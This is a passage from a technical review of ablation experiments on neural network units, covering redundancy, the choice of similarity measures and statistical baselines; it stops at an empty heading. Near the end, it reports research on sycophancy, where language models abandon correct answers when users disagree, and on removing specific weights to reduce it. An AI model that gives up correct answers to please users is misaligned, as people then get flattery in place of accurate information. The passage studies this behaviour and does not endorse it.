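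Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy hides the damage from deleting a unit. They studied AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of places. Deleting one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

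With 365 classes, the damage to the worst-hit one will always be fairly large, partly by luck. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues also deleted random mixtures of units, by rotating the layer's activations into a new set of coordinates and setting one coordinate to zero. Deleting a real unit generally did more damage to the worst-hit class than deleting a mixture did, so the damage isn't just luck.

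They also deleted units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose loss most reduced performance on a given class. Five deletions lowered performance on that class by about 28 points on average, and ten lowered it by more than 40. Deleting random units made almost no difference. These results agree with Morcos and colleagues' finding that selectivity is a poor guide to how much deleting a unit harms overall performance, and they explain why: each class relies heavily on a few units, which differ from class to class. Yoshida and Ohki found much the same arrangement in mice.

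Later work also considered how strongly units respond. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) divided the units in each layer of four image networks into 16 equal groups, according to their selectivity for a class and their average activity. They silenced one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class dropped in the network's ranking of 1,000 possible answers.

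Deleting the units that were both the most selective and the most active did the most damage in all four networks. In one layer of AlexNet, it lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places. Hayne and colleagues suggest that selectivity alone had looked unimportant because it groups these units with selective but less active ones that matter little.

This partly supports the view that strong units carry the representation. But zeroing a very active unit is a bigger change than zeroing a less active one, so activity would probably predict some damage in any network. Hayne and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on each group's activity, and it could identify the class very well from some groups whose deletion did no harm. Those units contain the information, but either the network doesn't use it or other units supply it too.

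### Diffused redundancy

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) measured how much information a random subset of a layer's neurons contains. They picked neurons at random from the layer just before the output in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then trained a new linear classifier, which takes weighted sums of its inputs, to do a different task using only those neurons.

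They define a layer's *diffused redundancy* as the fraction of its neurons that one can discard at random and still reach a chosen share of the full layer's accuracy:

$$\mathrm{DR} = 1 - \frac{f}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of neurons in the layer, and *f* is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that reaches that share on average. DR is therefore 1 minus the threshold fraction of the random curve. For example, if the share is 90% of full performance and the whole layer has an accuracy of 80%, random sets must average at least 72%.

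The table shows how much of the layer Nanda and colleagues could discard at this 90% level in four of their networks. Flowers and Pets are photo datasets with 102 and 37 classes.

| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
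| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

How redundant a layer is depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 needs only about 205 random neurons for CIFAR-10 but about 1,640 for Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that tasks with more classes need more neurons, but the number of classes can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, almost as many as Flowers, and ResNet50 needs only half its neurons for it.

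The percentages also partly reflect the width of the layer. For CIFAR-10, the table implies that about 115 neurons are enough in ViT S-16, 102 in ResNet18, and 205 in both ResNet50 and VGG16. The widest of these layers has more than ten times as many neurons as the narrowest, but the number needed only roughly doubles. These figures are rough because the researchers tried only a few set sizes and drew five random sets at each. Their experiments with narrower layers also suggest that width affects the percentage. When they retrained ResNet50 with only eight neurons in this layer, the network needed around 90% of them to get close to full accuracy.

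"Diffused" means that the result depends little on which neurons are drawn at random. In the eight-unit example, a random pair's score depended heavily on whether it included a strong unit. But Nanda and colleagues' random sets all gave very similar accuracies, which would be unlikely if a handful of neurons held all the information.

In *Representations of regular and irregular shapes by deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kalfas, Vinken and Vogels (2018) used the same reasoning when comparing image networks with neurons in monkey visual cortex. Random samples of 315 AlexNet units, 10% of those that responded differently to different shapes, could match the monkey data about as well as the full set. The scores varied little over 10,000 draws, so Kalfas and colleagues concluded that the match didn't depend on a small subset.

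Nanda and colleagues also compared random neurons with *principal components*, the combinations of neurons that capture as much of the layer's variation as possible. Once they kept more than about 20% of the layer, random neurons did nearly as well as the same number of top components. This suggests that neurons in these layers vary together so much that almost any large sample covers the main patterns.

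There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, Nanda and colleagues found that the small average loss falls mostly on a few classes, so the average can hide serious damage, as it did in Morcos and colleagues' experiments. Second, Nanda and colleagues trained a new classifier for every subset, whereas an ordinary ablation leaves the rest of the network unchanged. ResNet50's own output weights are fitted to all 2,048 neurons, so the network might do much worse with a random 205. Diffused redundancy therefore measures how much information a random subset contains, which could be far more than the original network can use after an ablation.

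Redundancy varies between models in text embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text for search and classification. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, kept only the first few dimensions of each embedding, deleting far more than the random half that Takeshita and colleagues removed. Two models classified texts almost as well with their first 8 dimensions, about 0.2% of the total, as with all of them. Another, E5-large, lost about 13 points when cut to 128 dimensions, or 12.5%. Performance fell more on search than on classification, probably because finding one text among many requires finer distinctions than sorting texts into a few groups.

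Some embedding models are trained to put the most useful information in their first dimensions. But *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) points out that even without this training, embeddings can remain useful after many of their dimensions are removed.

### Concentrated and duplicated at once

A representation can easily be both *concentrated*, meaning that a few units account for most of it, and *redundant*, meaning that other units carry the same information. A steep ranked curve is therefore compatible with good results from random subsets, because the two measure different things.

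Imagine 100 units that all respond to whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. Five strong units give +10 for a cat and −10 for a dog, and the other 95 give +1 and −1. If each unit contributes along its own direction, similarity is again the square root of the energy share, as in the eight-unit example. The five strong units have an energy of 500 out of 595, so

$$\text{similarity} = \sqrt{\frac{500}{595}} \approx 0.92.$$

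The ranked curve therefore passes 0.9 with only 5% of the units. About 77% of random sets of five contain no strong unit, and these have a similarity of √(5/595), or 0.09. The gap between ranked and random is very wide, even though the animal can be read perfectly from any one unit. Deleting the five strong units would lower the similarity to 0.40 without removing any information about cats and dogs.

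Noise makes each weak unit less reliable, but adding up the responses of many weak units can compensate. Suppose each unit's response also includes independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One weak unit then gives the right answer 84% of the time, the sum of five gives it 98.7% of the time, and the sum of all 95 is practically never wrong.

So the gap between the curves shows how unequal the responses are, but it can't reveal whether the weak units hold spare copies. Finding that out takes both a keep test and a removal test, scored on whether the information survives:

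| | The other units fail without the set | The other units manage without the set |
|---|---|---|
| **The set is enough by itself** | Concentrated, with no spare copy: Korznikov and colleagues' 11 units for predicting "eat" | Concentrated and duplicated: the five strong units in the cat-and-dog example |
| **The set is not enough by itself** | Necessary, but carrying little information: Sun and colleagues' four massive activations | Spread out: a random fifth of ResNet50's neurons, on Flowers |

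Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) found both concentration and redundancy in BERT, an older language model. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, they fed it human-written and AI-written texts and recorded 9,216 units. For each of six AI text generators, they trained a classifier with a penalty that forces it to use few units. Each classifier used between 45 and 62 units, less than 1% of the total.

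A classifier restricted to those units was right 86.5% to 97.2% of the time, depending on the generator, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for one that used all 9,216 units. But when the researchers set the selected units to their average values, the full classifier stayed about as accurate, so it could classify well from the other units alone.

Blicharz and Grunwald also copied the selected units' values from AI-written texts into the records of human-written ones. This made the full classifier change its answer to "AI" 10 to 16 times as often as copying random sets of the same size. They conclude that the selected units are sufficient to drive the classifier's decision. That conclusion seems too strong, because for five of the six generators at least 96% of the texts kept their original label.

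The way the two classifiers were trained may explain part of the result. When several units carry the same signal, a classifier penalized for using many units tends to keep one and discard the others. The full classifier was trained with a different kind of penalty, which tends to spread the weight across all the copies, so altering a few of them hardly affects it. The researchers changed the recorded values after BERT had processed the text, so the experiment shows that BERT's units contain duplicate information, but not whether BERT relies on the duplicates.

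### When targeted and random ablation do similar damage

If a representation is spread over many units, zeroing the units that seem most relevant should do little more harm than zeroing random ones. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Language Models as Artificial Learners*. They trained small language models on one language and then on English, to study how a first language influences a second. They zeroed the units that seemed to handle English grammar and tested whether the models still preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. For comparison, they also zeroed five random sets of units.

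When the units were dimensions of the hidden state, zeroing the grammar units did about as much damage as zeroing random ones. But when the units were individual neurons inside the attention and feed-forward layers, zeroing the grammar neurons lowered accuracy by about 3%, compared with less than 1% for random neurons. So for the same models on the same test, whether the representation looks spread out or fairly concentrated depends on the choice of unit.

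Issam and colleagues think that zeroing hidden-state dimensions harms the model in general. This is plausible, because every later layer depends on the hidden state, so zeroing any part of it can disrupt much of the model's computation. Targeted and random ablation can do similar damage because both do little or because both do a lot. Only the first case is good evidence of redundancy, so the size of the damage matters as well as the difference between the two kinds of ablation.

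The result also changed when the researchers put a translation in the model's first language before each English sentence. Zeroing the hidden-state grammar units then caused a loss of nearly 5%. Issam and colleagues suggest that later layers normally repair some of the damage, but that the translation shifts the grammar units towards the last layers, where few layers remain to repair it. If they are right, some of the apparent redundancy in removal tests comes from the network compensating after the removal rather than from a stored spare copy.

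The replacement value can also narrow the gap between ablating top-ranked units and ablating random ones. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced their top 1% of syntax units with an average value instead of zero, accuracy fell by 7.88%, about as much as with zero, but the loss from random units rose from 1.68% to 5.82%. The gap shrank almost entirely because ablating random units did more harm, which is little evidence that grammar is spread more widely.

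Some abilities do seem to depend on a few components. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on *attention heads*, the separate parts that make up each attention layer. Zeroing the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's results on it by 40.6%, compared with about 6% for five random heads. Replacing the five heads' outputs with average values instead of zeros lowered results by 36.3%, and general performance fell by only about 1% either way. This suggests that the other heads can't replace these five. But each head outputs many numbers, so the ability could still be spread over many units within the five.

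## The view that the curves say little about internal organisation

Bertram and colleagues reject an assumption behind the debate over whether a few strong units or many weaker ones carry a representation, namely that the curves show how a network divides its work among its units. They agree that a small set of neurons can match the full population's similarity scores, but they conclude that these scores reveal little about what the other neurons do. In their view, the scores measure what one can read out from a population, and two populations with the same scores can differ greatly in how their units share the work.

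The similarity scores RSA (representational similarity analysis) and CKA (centred kernel alignment) both measure whether inputs that evoke similar responses in one population also do so in another.

### Plotting inputs and plotting units

There are two ways to plot a representation's table of responses, which has a row for each input and a column for each unit. In the first, each point is an input, and two inputs lie close together if the whole population of units responds to them similarly. Bertram and colleagues call this plot the *decoding manifold*, because tight groups of points mean that one can work out the input from the responses. In the second, the *encoding manifold*, each point is a unit, and two units lie close together if they respond similarly to the same inputs.

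Dyballa, Rudzite and colleagues (2024) introduced the plot of units in *Population encoding of stimulus features along the visual hierarchy*. They first tried it on a simulated circuit in which each neuron prefers lines at a certain angle and excites neurons with similar preferences. The method arranged the neurons in a ring, the structure built into the circuit, using only their responses.

They then applied it to real neurons from mice. The 1,149 neurons from the retina formed separate clusters, several of which matched single cell types. The 640 neurons from V1 formed a continuous cloud, across which preferences changed gradually. But when the researchers plotted the stimuli instead of the neurons, they could tell the stimuli apart in both areas.

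Two populations of units can match in one plot and differ in the other. For example, suppose each population has eight units that respond to a dot moving in direction θ, and each unit's response is 1 + cos(θ − φ), where φ is its preferred direction. In population A, four units prefer 0° and four prefer 90°. In population B, the preferred directions are spaced 45° apart around the full circle.

When the dot's direction changes from 0° to 90°, four units in A fall from 2 to 1 and the other four rise from 1 to 2. The squared changes add up to 8. In B, two units don't change, four change by 1 and two change by √2, so the total is 4 + 4, which is also 8. The same thing happens for any two directions:

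$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}\big[\cos(\theta_1-\varphi_i)-\cos(\theta_2-\varphi_i)\big]^2 = 8\,\big[1-\cos(\theta_1-\theta_2)\big].$$

Each pair of inputs is therefore the same distance apart in A as in B, and RSA and CKA both equal 1. Yet the units of A form two tight clusters, while those of B form a ring.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that CKA measures how closely the best linear readouts of two populations agree on average across a range of decoding tasks.

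The part of a model that looks most like the brain can also differ between the two plots. In *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) studied a large network trained to predict the activity of mouse neurons from video. When they plotted the inputs, the network's recurrent stage, which carries information forward in time, looked most like V1. The final output stage was the closest match in the plot of units, although many of its units gave brief responses that the researchers didn't find in V1.

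### What Gromov-Wasserstein similarity compares

Bertram and colleagues needed a score for comparing two plots of units without knowing which unit in one corresponds to which in the other. Gromov-Wasserstein (GW) similarity does this by comparing the distances within each plot, much as one could match two maps without place names by using only the distances between towns. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* uses the same technique to match people's judgements of which colours look alike to those of language models, without information about which colour is which.

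Bertram and colleagues build each plot in three steps:

1. They find a small number of response patterns that recur across the population, usually between 8 and 17, and describe each neuron by how strongly it shows each pattern.
2. They link neurons with similar descriptions.
3. They turn the network of links into coordinates, so that closely linked neurons end up near each other.

The GW distance between plots *X* and *Y* is then

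$$\mathrm{GW}(X,Y)=\sqrt{\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,i',j,j'}\big|C_X^{ii'}-C_Y^{jj'}\big|^2\,\pi_{ij}\,\pi_{i'j'}}.$$

Here $C_X^{ii'}$ is the distance between units *i* and *i′* in the first plot, and $C_Y^{jj'}$ is the distance between *j* and *j′* in the second. The matching π specifies how much of each unit in *X* to pair with each unit in *Y*, and the algorithm looks for the matching with the smallest total mismatch. To get a similarity, the researchers divide this distance by the distance from the full plot to one with all its units at a single point, then subtract the result from 1, so two plots of the same shape score 1.

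### How few neurons the scores need

Bertram and colleagues shrank populations from the mouse retina and visual cortex in stages, down to a single neuron, and compared what was left with the full population. They chose the neurons at random or by one of five rankings:

- how sharply the neuron's early response bends over time
- how steady its response is later on
- how much its response varies between stimuli
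- how selective it is for orientation
- how much it contributes to the first principal component, the one that captures the most variation

They tried both the top and the bottom of each ranking, which makes eleven procedures with the random one.

Four of the eight measures use responses averaged over time: RSA, CKA, the accuracy of guessing a stimulus from its nearest neighbours, and a Procrustes score, which measures how well one cloud of inputs fits another after rotation. The other four use the responses as they change over time.

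With the best selection strategy, all the measures levelled off near their maximum at about 5% of the neurons or fewer. RSA and CKA stayed near the maximum even for random sets of moderate size. The 5% figure is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the best strategy using the same scores they report.

Wang and colleagues ranked neurons by response magnitude and found that the top 12% were enough. None of the five rankings here uses plain response magnitude. The closest is contribution to the first principal component, since neurons whose responses vary a lot tend to contribute more to it. The top 5% by this ranking reproduced most of the full population's scores, while the bottom 5% did substantially worse. Both sets came from a small region of the plot of units.

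Ranking by response size would probably also favour one region of the plot. In *Functional organization and natural scene responses across mouse visual cortical areas*, Dyballa, Field and colleagues (2026) found that firing rates changed smoothly across the plot in V1 and five other visual areas, and that neurons with high rates tended to be less selective for orientation. The most active neurons in such a recording would be a biased sample of the population, even if they were enough to identify the stimulus.

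Neurons can share information without being interchangeable, so the difference between the top and bottom sets does not rule out redundancy. Bertram and colleagues argue that it does, because interchangeable neurons would score equally well whichever set they came from. But the difference rules out only the idea that any neuron can replace any other. In the cat-and-dog example, the five strong units and the 95 weak ones all signal the same thing, yet five weak units would score far below the five strong ones. If many neurons carried overlapping information, one would also expect random sets to score well, as they do.

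### Spread-out sets and clustered sets

The next experiment compared sets of about 100 neurons that were either spread out or clustered in the plot of units. For a spread-out set, the researchers chose 50 neurons as far apart as possible and added the nearest neighbour of each. For a clustered set, they chose ten neurons as far apart as possible and added nine neighbours of each. They built five sets of each kind for 17 recordings and artificial networks. The table gives average scores for six of the 17, with the spread-out sets first.

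| Population and stimuli | Nearest-neighbour accuracy | RSA | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse retina | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.89 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| V1, moving dots and lines | 0.87 / 0.88 | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| V1, striped gratings | 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.93 |
| V1, natural videos | not reported | 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| Network predicting mouse neurons | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.75 | 0.94 / 0.85 |
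| Vision transformer | 0.90 / 0.87 | 0.94 / 0.98 | 0.85 / 0.96 |

In the mouse recordings, RSA and CKA scores are nearly the same for the two kinds of set, and when they do differ, the clustered set often scores slightly higher. The differences are larger in the artificial networks, but their direction varies. In the network that predicts mouse neurons, clustering lowers RSA by 0.13, whereas in the vision transformer it raises CKA by 0.11.

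The most striking exception is nearest-neighbour accuracy for V1 and gratings, which falls from 0.80 for the spread-out sets to 0.20 for the clustered sets, both with a standard deviation of 0.40. For accuracies between 0 and 1, these figures would result if four of the five spread-out sets scored 1 and the other scored 0, with the reverse for the clustered sets. So the drop seems to come from three sets out of five switching from complete success to complete failure. In another visual area, the clustered sets did better, at 1.00 against 0.87. These results are too erratic to show that clustering makes stimuli harder to identify.

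GW similarity was higher for the spread-out sets in every comparison the researchers tested. But they had built those sets to cover the plot of units evenly, and GW similarity measures how well a set reproduces the shape of that plot, so the difference is unsurprising.

The way the researchers chose the clustered sets also helps explain the similar RSA and CKA scores. The ten clusters are as far apart as possible, so together they still sample most of the population's range. A hundred neurons is also about 9% of the retinal neurons that Dyballa and colleagues recorded and 16% of the V1 neurons, well above the 5% at which the best sets level off. The experiment shows that these scores are insensitive to how evenly a set covers the population, but they can differ a lot when all the neurons come from one region, as they did for the top and bottom 5%.

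### A network trained to cluster its units

The recordings can't show what happens when organisation changes and everything else stays the same. To get closer to this, Bertram and colleagues trained a small image network to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and studied a layer of 800 units. They then trained other copies with an extra term in the *loss*, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

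$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{digits}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{cluster}}.$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second pushes units that are most excited by the same digit towards similar responses, and units that are most excited by different digits towards different ones. The number λ sets how strongly it does this.

Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of digits correctly. The main comparison uses 20 networks trained with λ = 0 and 20 with λ = 10:

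| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes score | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| GW similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 0.318 | 0.282 |

The scores in the first four rows measure similarity to the ordinary networks. Those in the first column are below 1, presumably because networks that start from different random weights never turn out quite the same.

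The clustering nearly halved GW similarity without significantly affecting RSA, CKA or the Procrustes score. This experiment is the most persuasive, because the researchers changed the organisation themselves instead of picking neurons that already differed. At λ = 50 the clustering also lowered accuracy and the other scores, so the effect is specific to GW similarity only when the clustering is weaker.

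It matters more if the reorganised networks also work differently. To test this, the researchers estimated how much each unit contributed to the network's output for each digit, multiplying the unit's response by the output's sensitivity to it. In the clustered networks, each digit relied on fewer units and shared fewer of them with other digits. The *entropy* of the contributions, which is higher when they are spread more evenly, fell from 5.919 to 5.756. Raising *e* to these powers gives the equivalent number of equally important units, which fell from about 372 to 316. The change is real but much smaller than the drop in GW similarity might suggest.

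The difference on blurred digits is also small. The clustered networks were 3.6 percentage points less accurate on average, and the difference was significant only when the researchers pooled all the heavy blur levels. Still, one would hope to predict such a difference from a similarity score, and it was not detectable in the RSA or CKA scores.

Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the network is shallow and the clustering loss quite specific, so the result may not hold for deeper networks or for ones trained normally. The loss also changes several properties at once, making units more selective as well as more clustered, so the experiment can't show which change made the networks worse at classifying blurred digits. GW similarity is a fairly new measure of organisation and still needs validation in more varied settings, including circuits whose wiring is known.

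### What a defender of the ranked test can reply

A defender of the ranked test can accept nearly all of this critique. The test measures how many units are enough for a particular readout, whether or not those units form clusters. Wang and colleagues' 12% is such a measurement, and the critique doesn't change it. If anything, finding that 5% of neurons can be enough supports the claim that small sets suffice. Bertram and colleagues write that their results "do not invalidate decoding-based similarity metrics".

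They object to the next step, which is to infer from "these 12% are enough" that "the other 88% do little". The other neurons may respond to features of the input that the score doesn't measure. In the retina, for example, a set drawn from one region of the plot can score well even though it leaves out most of the known cell types. But this shows only that the remaining neurons respond differently, and further experiments would be needed to find out whether the mouse uses those differences.

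Readouts that predict about equally well can also depend on different units. In *Representation with a capital 'R'*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle used a layer of the image network AlexNet to predict activity in a face-selective area of the human brain. They fitted two linear models, one of which could use only a few units, all with positive weights, and the two predicted new data about equally well. They then silenced the 1% of units with the largest weights in each model and measured how much AlexNet's recognition of each of 1,000 categories declined. The correlation between the two sets of declines was only 0.149.

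Theory also suggests that readout sometimes constrains organisation. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, consider two networks of the same general design that solve the same task. They prove that if a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activity into the other's at two successive layers, the individual units that the task needs must also match, apart from their scale.

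The proof relies on the nonlinear step between the layers. A common type of unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises linearly, so its response has a kink at the threshold. A linear map can't remove a kink. So if the two networks match both before and after this step, their kinks must line up, and so must the units that produce them.

The theorem guarantees a match for at least a fraction *m*/*d* of a layer's units, where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number with which a network of that design could solve the task. If a layer has 800 units but the task needs only 80, only 10% of the units have to match. Recognising handwritten digits is easy, so the 800-unit layer in the MNIST experiment probably has far more units than it needs, and much of it could be reorganised without contradicting the theorem. The same is probably true of ResNet50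 on CIFAR-10, where Nanda and colleagues could discard a random 90% of a layer and keep most of the network's accuracy. The guarantee is strongest for small networks on hard tasks, because they have few spare units.

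## Does ranking by response size find important units or only large ones?

Ranking units by response size always finds the large ones, but it is harder to tell whether those units do anything special. A large unit usually contributes a lot to whatever the network computes, even if its connections are random. It therefore helps to work out what result the ablation test would give in a network with random connections.

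### What random weights would produce

Suppose a layer has many units with responses $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_N$, and its output is

$$\mathbf{y}=\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i\,\mathbf{w}_i.$$

Each weight vector $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a list of *D* random numbers with mean zero and the same variance σ². The weights are untrained, so the units differ only in how strongly they respond.

Now keep a set *S* of the units and silence the rest. The cosine similarity to the full output follows in four steps:

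1. The full output is the sum of two vectors, $\mathbf{y}_S$ from the kept units and $\mathbf{y}_R$ from the rest.
2. Each of the *D* numbers in $\mathbf{y}_S$ is a sum of independent random terms, so the squared length of $\mathbf{y}_S$ is close to $D\sigma^2\sum_{i\in S}r_i^2$. The same formula holds for the rest.
3. The two vectors have no weights in common, so their directions are unrelated. In a high-dimensional space, this makes them nearly perpendicular. Their cosine is typically about 1/√*D* in size, or 0.03 for an output of 1,024 numbers.
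4. When $\mathbf{y}_S$ and $\mathbf{y}_R$ are perpendicular, the cosine between $\mathbf{y}_S$ and $\mathbf{y}$ is the length of the first divided by the length of the second.

Putting these together gives

$$\text{similarity}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\in S}r_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}r_i^2}},$$

which is the square root of the energy share, as in the eight-unit example. That example needed vectors at exact right angles. Here random vectors are enough, even if the units far outnumber the output's dimensions.

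A random fraction *p* of the units holds, on average, a fraction *p* of the energy. If there are many units and none dominates, the similarity is about √*p*, so a random set needs 81% of the units to reach 0.9.

The ranked curve depends on how unequal the responses are. A convenient assumption is that they are *log-normal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Scale the responses so that the median is 1, and write each one as $e^{sz}$, where *z* comes from a standard bell curve and *s* is the standard deviation of the log responses. A unit's energy is then $e^{2sz}$. Multiplying the bell curve by this factor gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved from 0 to 2*s*. The share of the energy held by the top fraction *p* of units is therefore

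$$\Phi\big(2s+\Phi^{-1}(p)\big),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The ranked set needs an energy share of 0.81 to reach a cosine of 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.81) is 0.878, it needs a fraction Φ(0.878 − 2*s*) of the units. For *s* = 1, this is Φ(−1.122), or about 13%.

| Standard deviation of log responses, *s* | Response of a unit one standard deviation above the median | Ranked units needed for 0.9 | Random units needed for 0.9 |
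|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 times the median | 81% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 45% | 81% |
| 0.75 | 2.1 times | 27% | 81% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 13% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 times | 1.7% | 81% |

So skewed responses alone can produce a wide gap between the ranked and random curves. A removal test has the same problem. With *s* = 1, removing the top 13% of units lowers the similarity to 0.44, while removing a random 13% lowers it only to 0.93. The top units look both sufficient and necessary, even though the network has learned nothing about which units to use.

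Those units are important in the sense that they produce four-fifths of the output's energy, but they have no special role. A different 13% of the units would have been just as important if they had responded as strongly.

The 13% is close to the 12% in the mouse study, but this is a coincidence of choosing *s* = 1. The calculation uses cosine similarity, whereas Wang and colleagues used SSIM and a network with attention and several further layers. The roughly log-normal distribution they report is of attention weights between neurons, so it can't be used to set *s* for the neurons' responses. The baseline shows only that skew could produce a gap like theirs. To find out whether it did, one could repeat the keep test on an untrained copy of their network, using the same recorded responses. If the untrained copy gave nearly the same two curves, the gap would be very little evidence of what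 the network had learned.

### When the weights partly agree

Weights in a trained network are unlikely to be completely independent. Suppose each unit's weight vector is the sum of a vector that all units share and a random part of its own. If all the responses are positive, the shared parts add up, while the random parts largely cancel.

Scale the full output to length 1, and let *a* be the fraction of its squared length that lies along the shared direction. Keeping a random fraction *p* of the units shrinks the shared part to *p* times its original length, but shrinks the random part only to √*p* times. The cosine with the full output is then

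$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{p^2a+p(1-a)}}=\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-a(1-p)}}.$$

With *a* = 0, this is √*p* again. With *a* = 0.9, a random set reaches a similarity of 0.9 with 30% of the units, compared with 81% when *a* = 0. The share needed falls less for the ranked set; for *s* = 1, it drops from 13% to about 8%.

The units' weight vectors need to agree only slightly for their shared direction to dominate the output. With 10,000 units and *s* = 1, the shared direction accounts for 90% of the output's squared length when the average cosine between two units' weight vectors is only about 0.0024. A correlation this small would be hard to notice by looking at pairs of units.

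This matters for the view that representations are spread over many units. If random sets score well on cosine similarity, the units might hold spare copies of the same information, or they might only push the output slightly in a common direction, which could be nearly the same for every input. Tests that measure whether the information survives, like those of Nanda and colleagues, avoid this particular problem.

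### The same units every time, or different ones?

The calculation so far concerns a single input. If researchers re-rank the units for every input, a steep ranked curve shows that each response is sparse. To show that the same units matter across inputs, they have to use one fixed set.

The log-normal model shows how far apart the two answers can be. Let *s* = 1 for every input, and suppose the differences between units have two sources. Some units respond more strongly than others on average, and each unit also varies independently from one input to the next. Ranking separately for each input uses both kinds of difference, so it always needs 13% of the units. A fixed ranking by average response uses only the lasting differences. One therefore replaces *s* in the formula with the standard deviation of those differences:

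- If half the variance in log responses is lasting, a fixed set needs 30% of the units.
- If a quarter is lasting, it needs 45%.
- If none is, it needs 81%, the same as a random set.

The 12% figure from the mouse study could come from either kind of ranking. Plotting the results of both rankings on the same axes would show whether a recording has a fixed group of neurons that respond strongly.

Yoshida and Ohki found that different images activate different neurons in mice, and small artificial networks behave similarly. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020), Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues trained three image classifiers, one each on handwritten digits, old Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They mapped each network's 17,280 neurons, placing those with similar responses close together, and coloured each neuron by how strongly it responded to a picture. In the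 clothing network, a picture of trousers and a picture of another garment activated different clusters of neurons.

When units are ranked separately for each input and the score is decoding accuracy, the pattern of zeros also carries information, because the choice of units depends on the input. In Tang and colleagues' keep test, for example, five or six neurons per image kept their responses. A decoder could learn something just from which neurons those were, since about a thousand others must have responded less strongly. A random set chosen without looking at the image doesn't provide this information, so the comparison with random sets is less even. Ranking per input is still suitable for measuring how much information the strongest responses carry, including which neurons produced them.

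### Ranking and scoring on the same data

Neural recordings are noisy, so some units will rank near the top by chance. If researchers score the top-ranked units on the same recording they used for the ranking, the noise that raised some units' responses also inflates the score.

Suppose a researcher records the responses to an input twice. In each recording, the log responses have a standard deviation of *s*, and the correlation between the two recordings is ρ. If the researcher ranks the units on the first recording and measures their energy share on the second, the top fraction *p* holds

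$$\Phi\big(2\rho s+\Phi^{-1}(p)\big).$$

For *s* = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the ranked curve reaches 0.9 with 45% of the units. If the ranked set is scored on the first recording instead, the curve reaches 0.9 with 13% of the units for any ρ, even ρ = 0, where every apparent difference between units is noise.

Held-out data removes this bias, but it can make a representation look less concentrated than it is, because noise in the recording puts some of the truly strong units too low in the ranking. In the example with ρ = 0.5, a perfect ranking would need 30% of the units, which is between the two estimates. Averaging over more repeats brings both estimates closer to the true figure.

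The responses in the mouse study are averages over repeated showings of each image. With the separate responses, one could rank the neurons on one showing and rebuild the map from another. Ranking and scoring on the same data is fine for measuring how concentrated one recorded pattern was, but not for making claims about the neurons themselves.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) give a good example of keeping selection separate from scoring in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They study *sycophancy*, here meaning that a language model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees with it. They ablate individual weights, the fixed numbers by which the network multiplies its responses, instead of whole units. For each model, they choose 1,000 weights out of billions using 512 examples of the model giving in, then set those weights to zero.

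They then tested the models on new questions. On held-out questions from the same datasets, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave in 57.4% of the time before the ablation and 37.5% after it. On a dataset they hadn't used to select the weights, the rate fell from 58.9% to 39.0%. Both drops are 19.9 percentage points, so the chosen weights don't just reflect quirks of the original questions.

Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection with newly drawn examples. On average, two selections had 85% of their weights in common in Llama and 70% in Qwen2.5-7B. So up to about 30% of a selected set can depend on which examples the researchers drew, even when the set as a whole generalises well.

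### Comparing units of equal size

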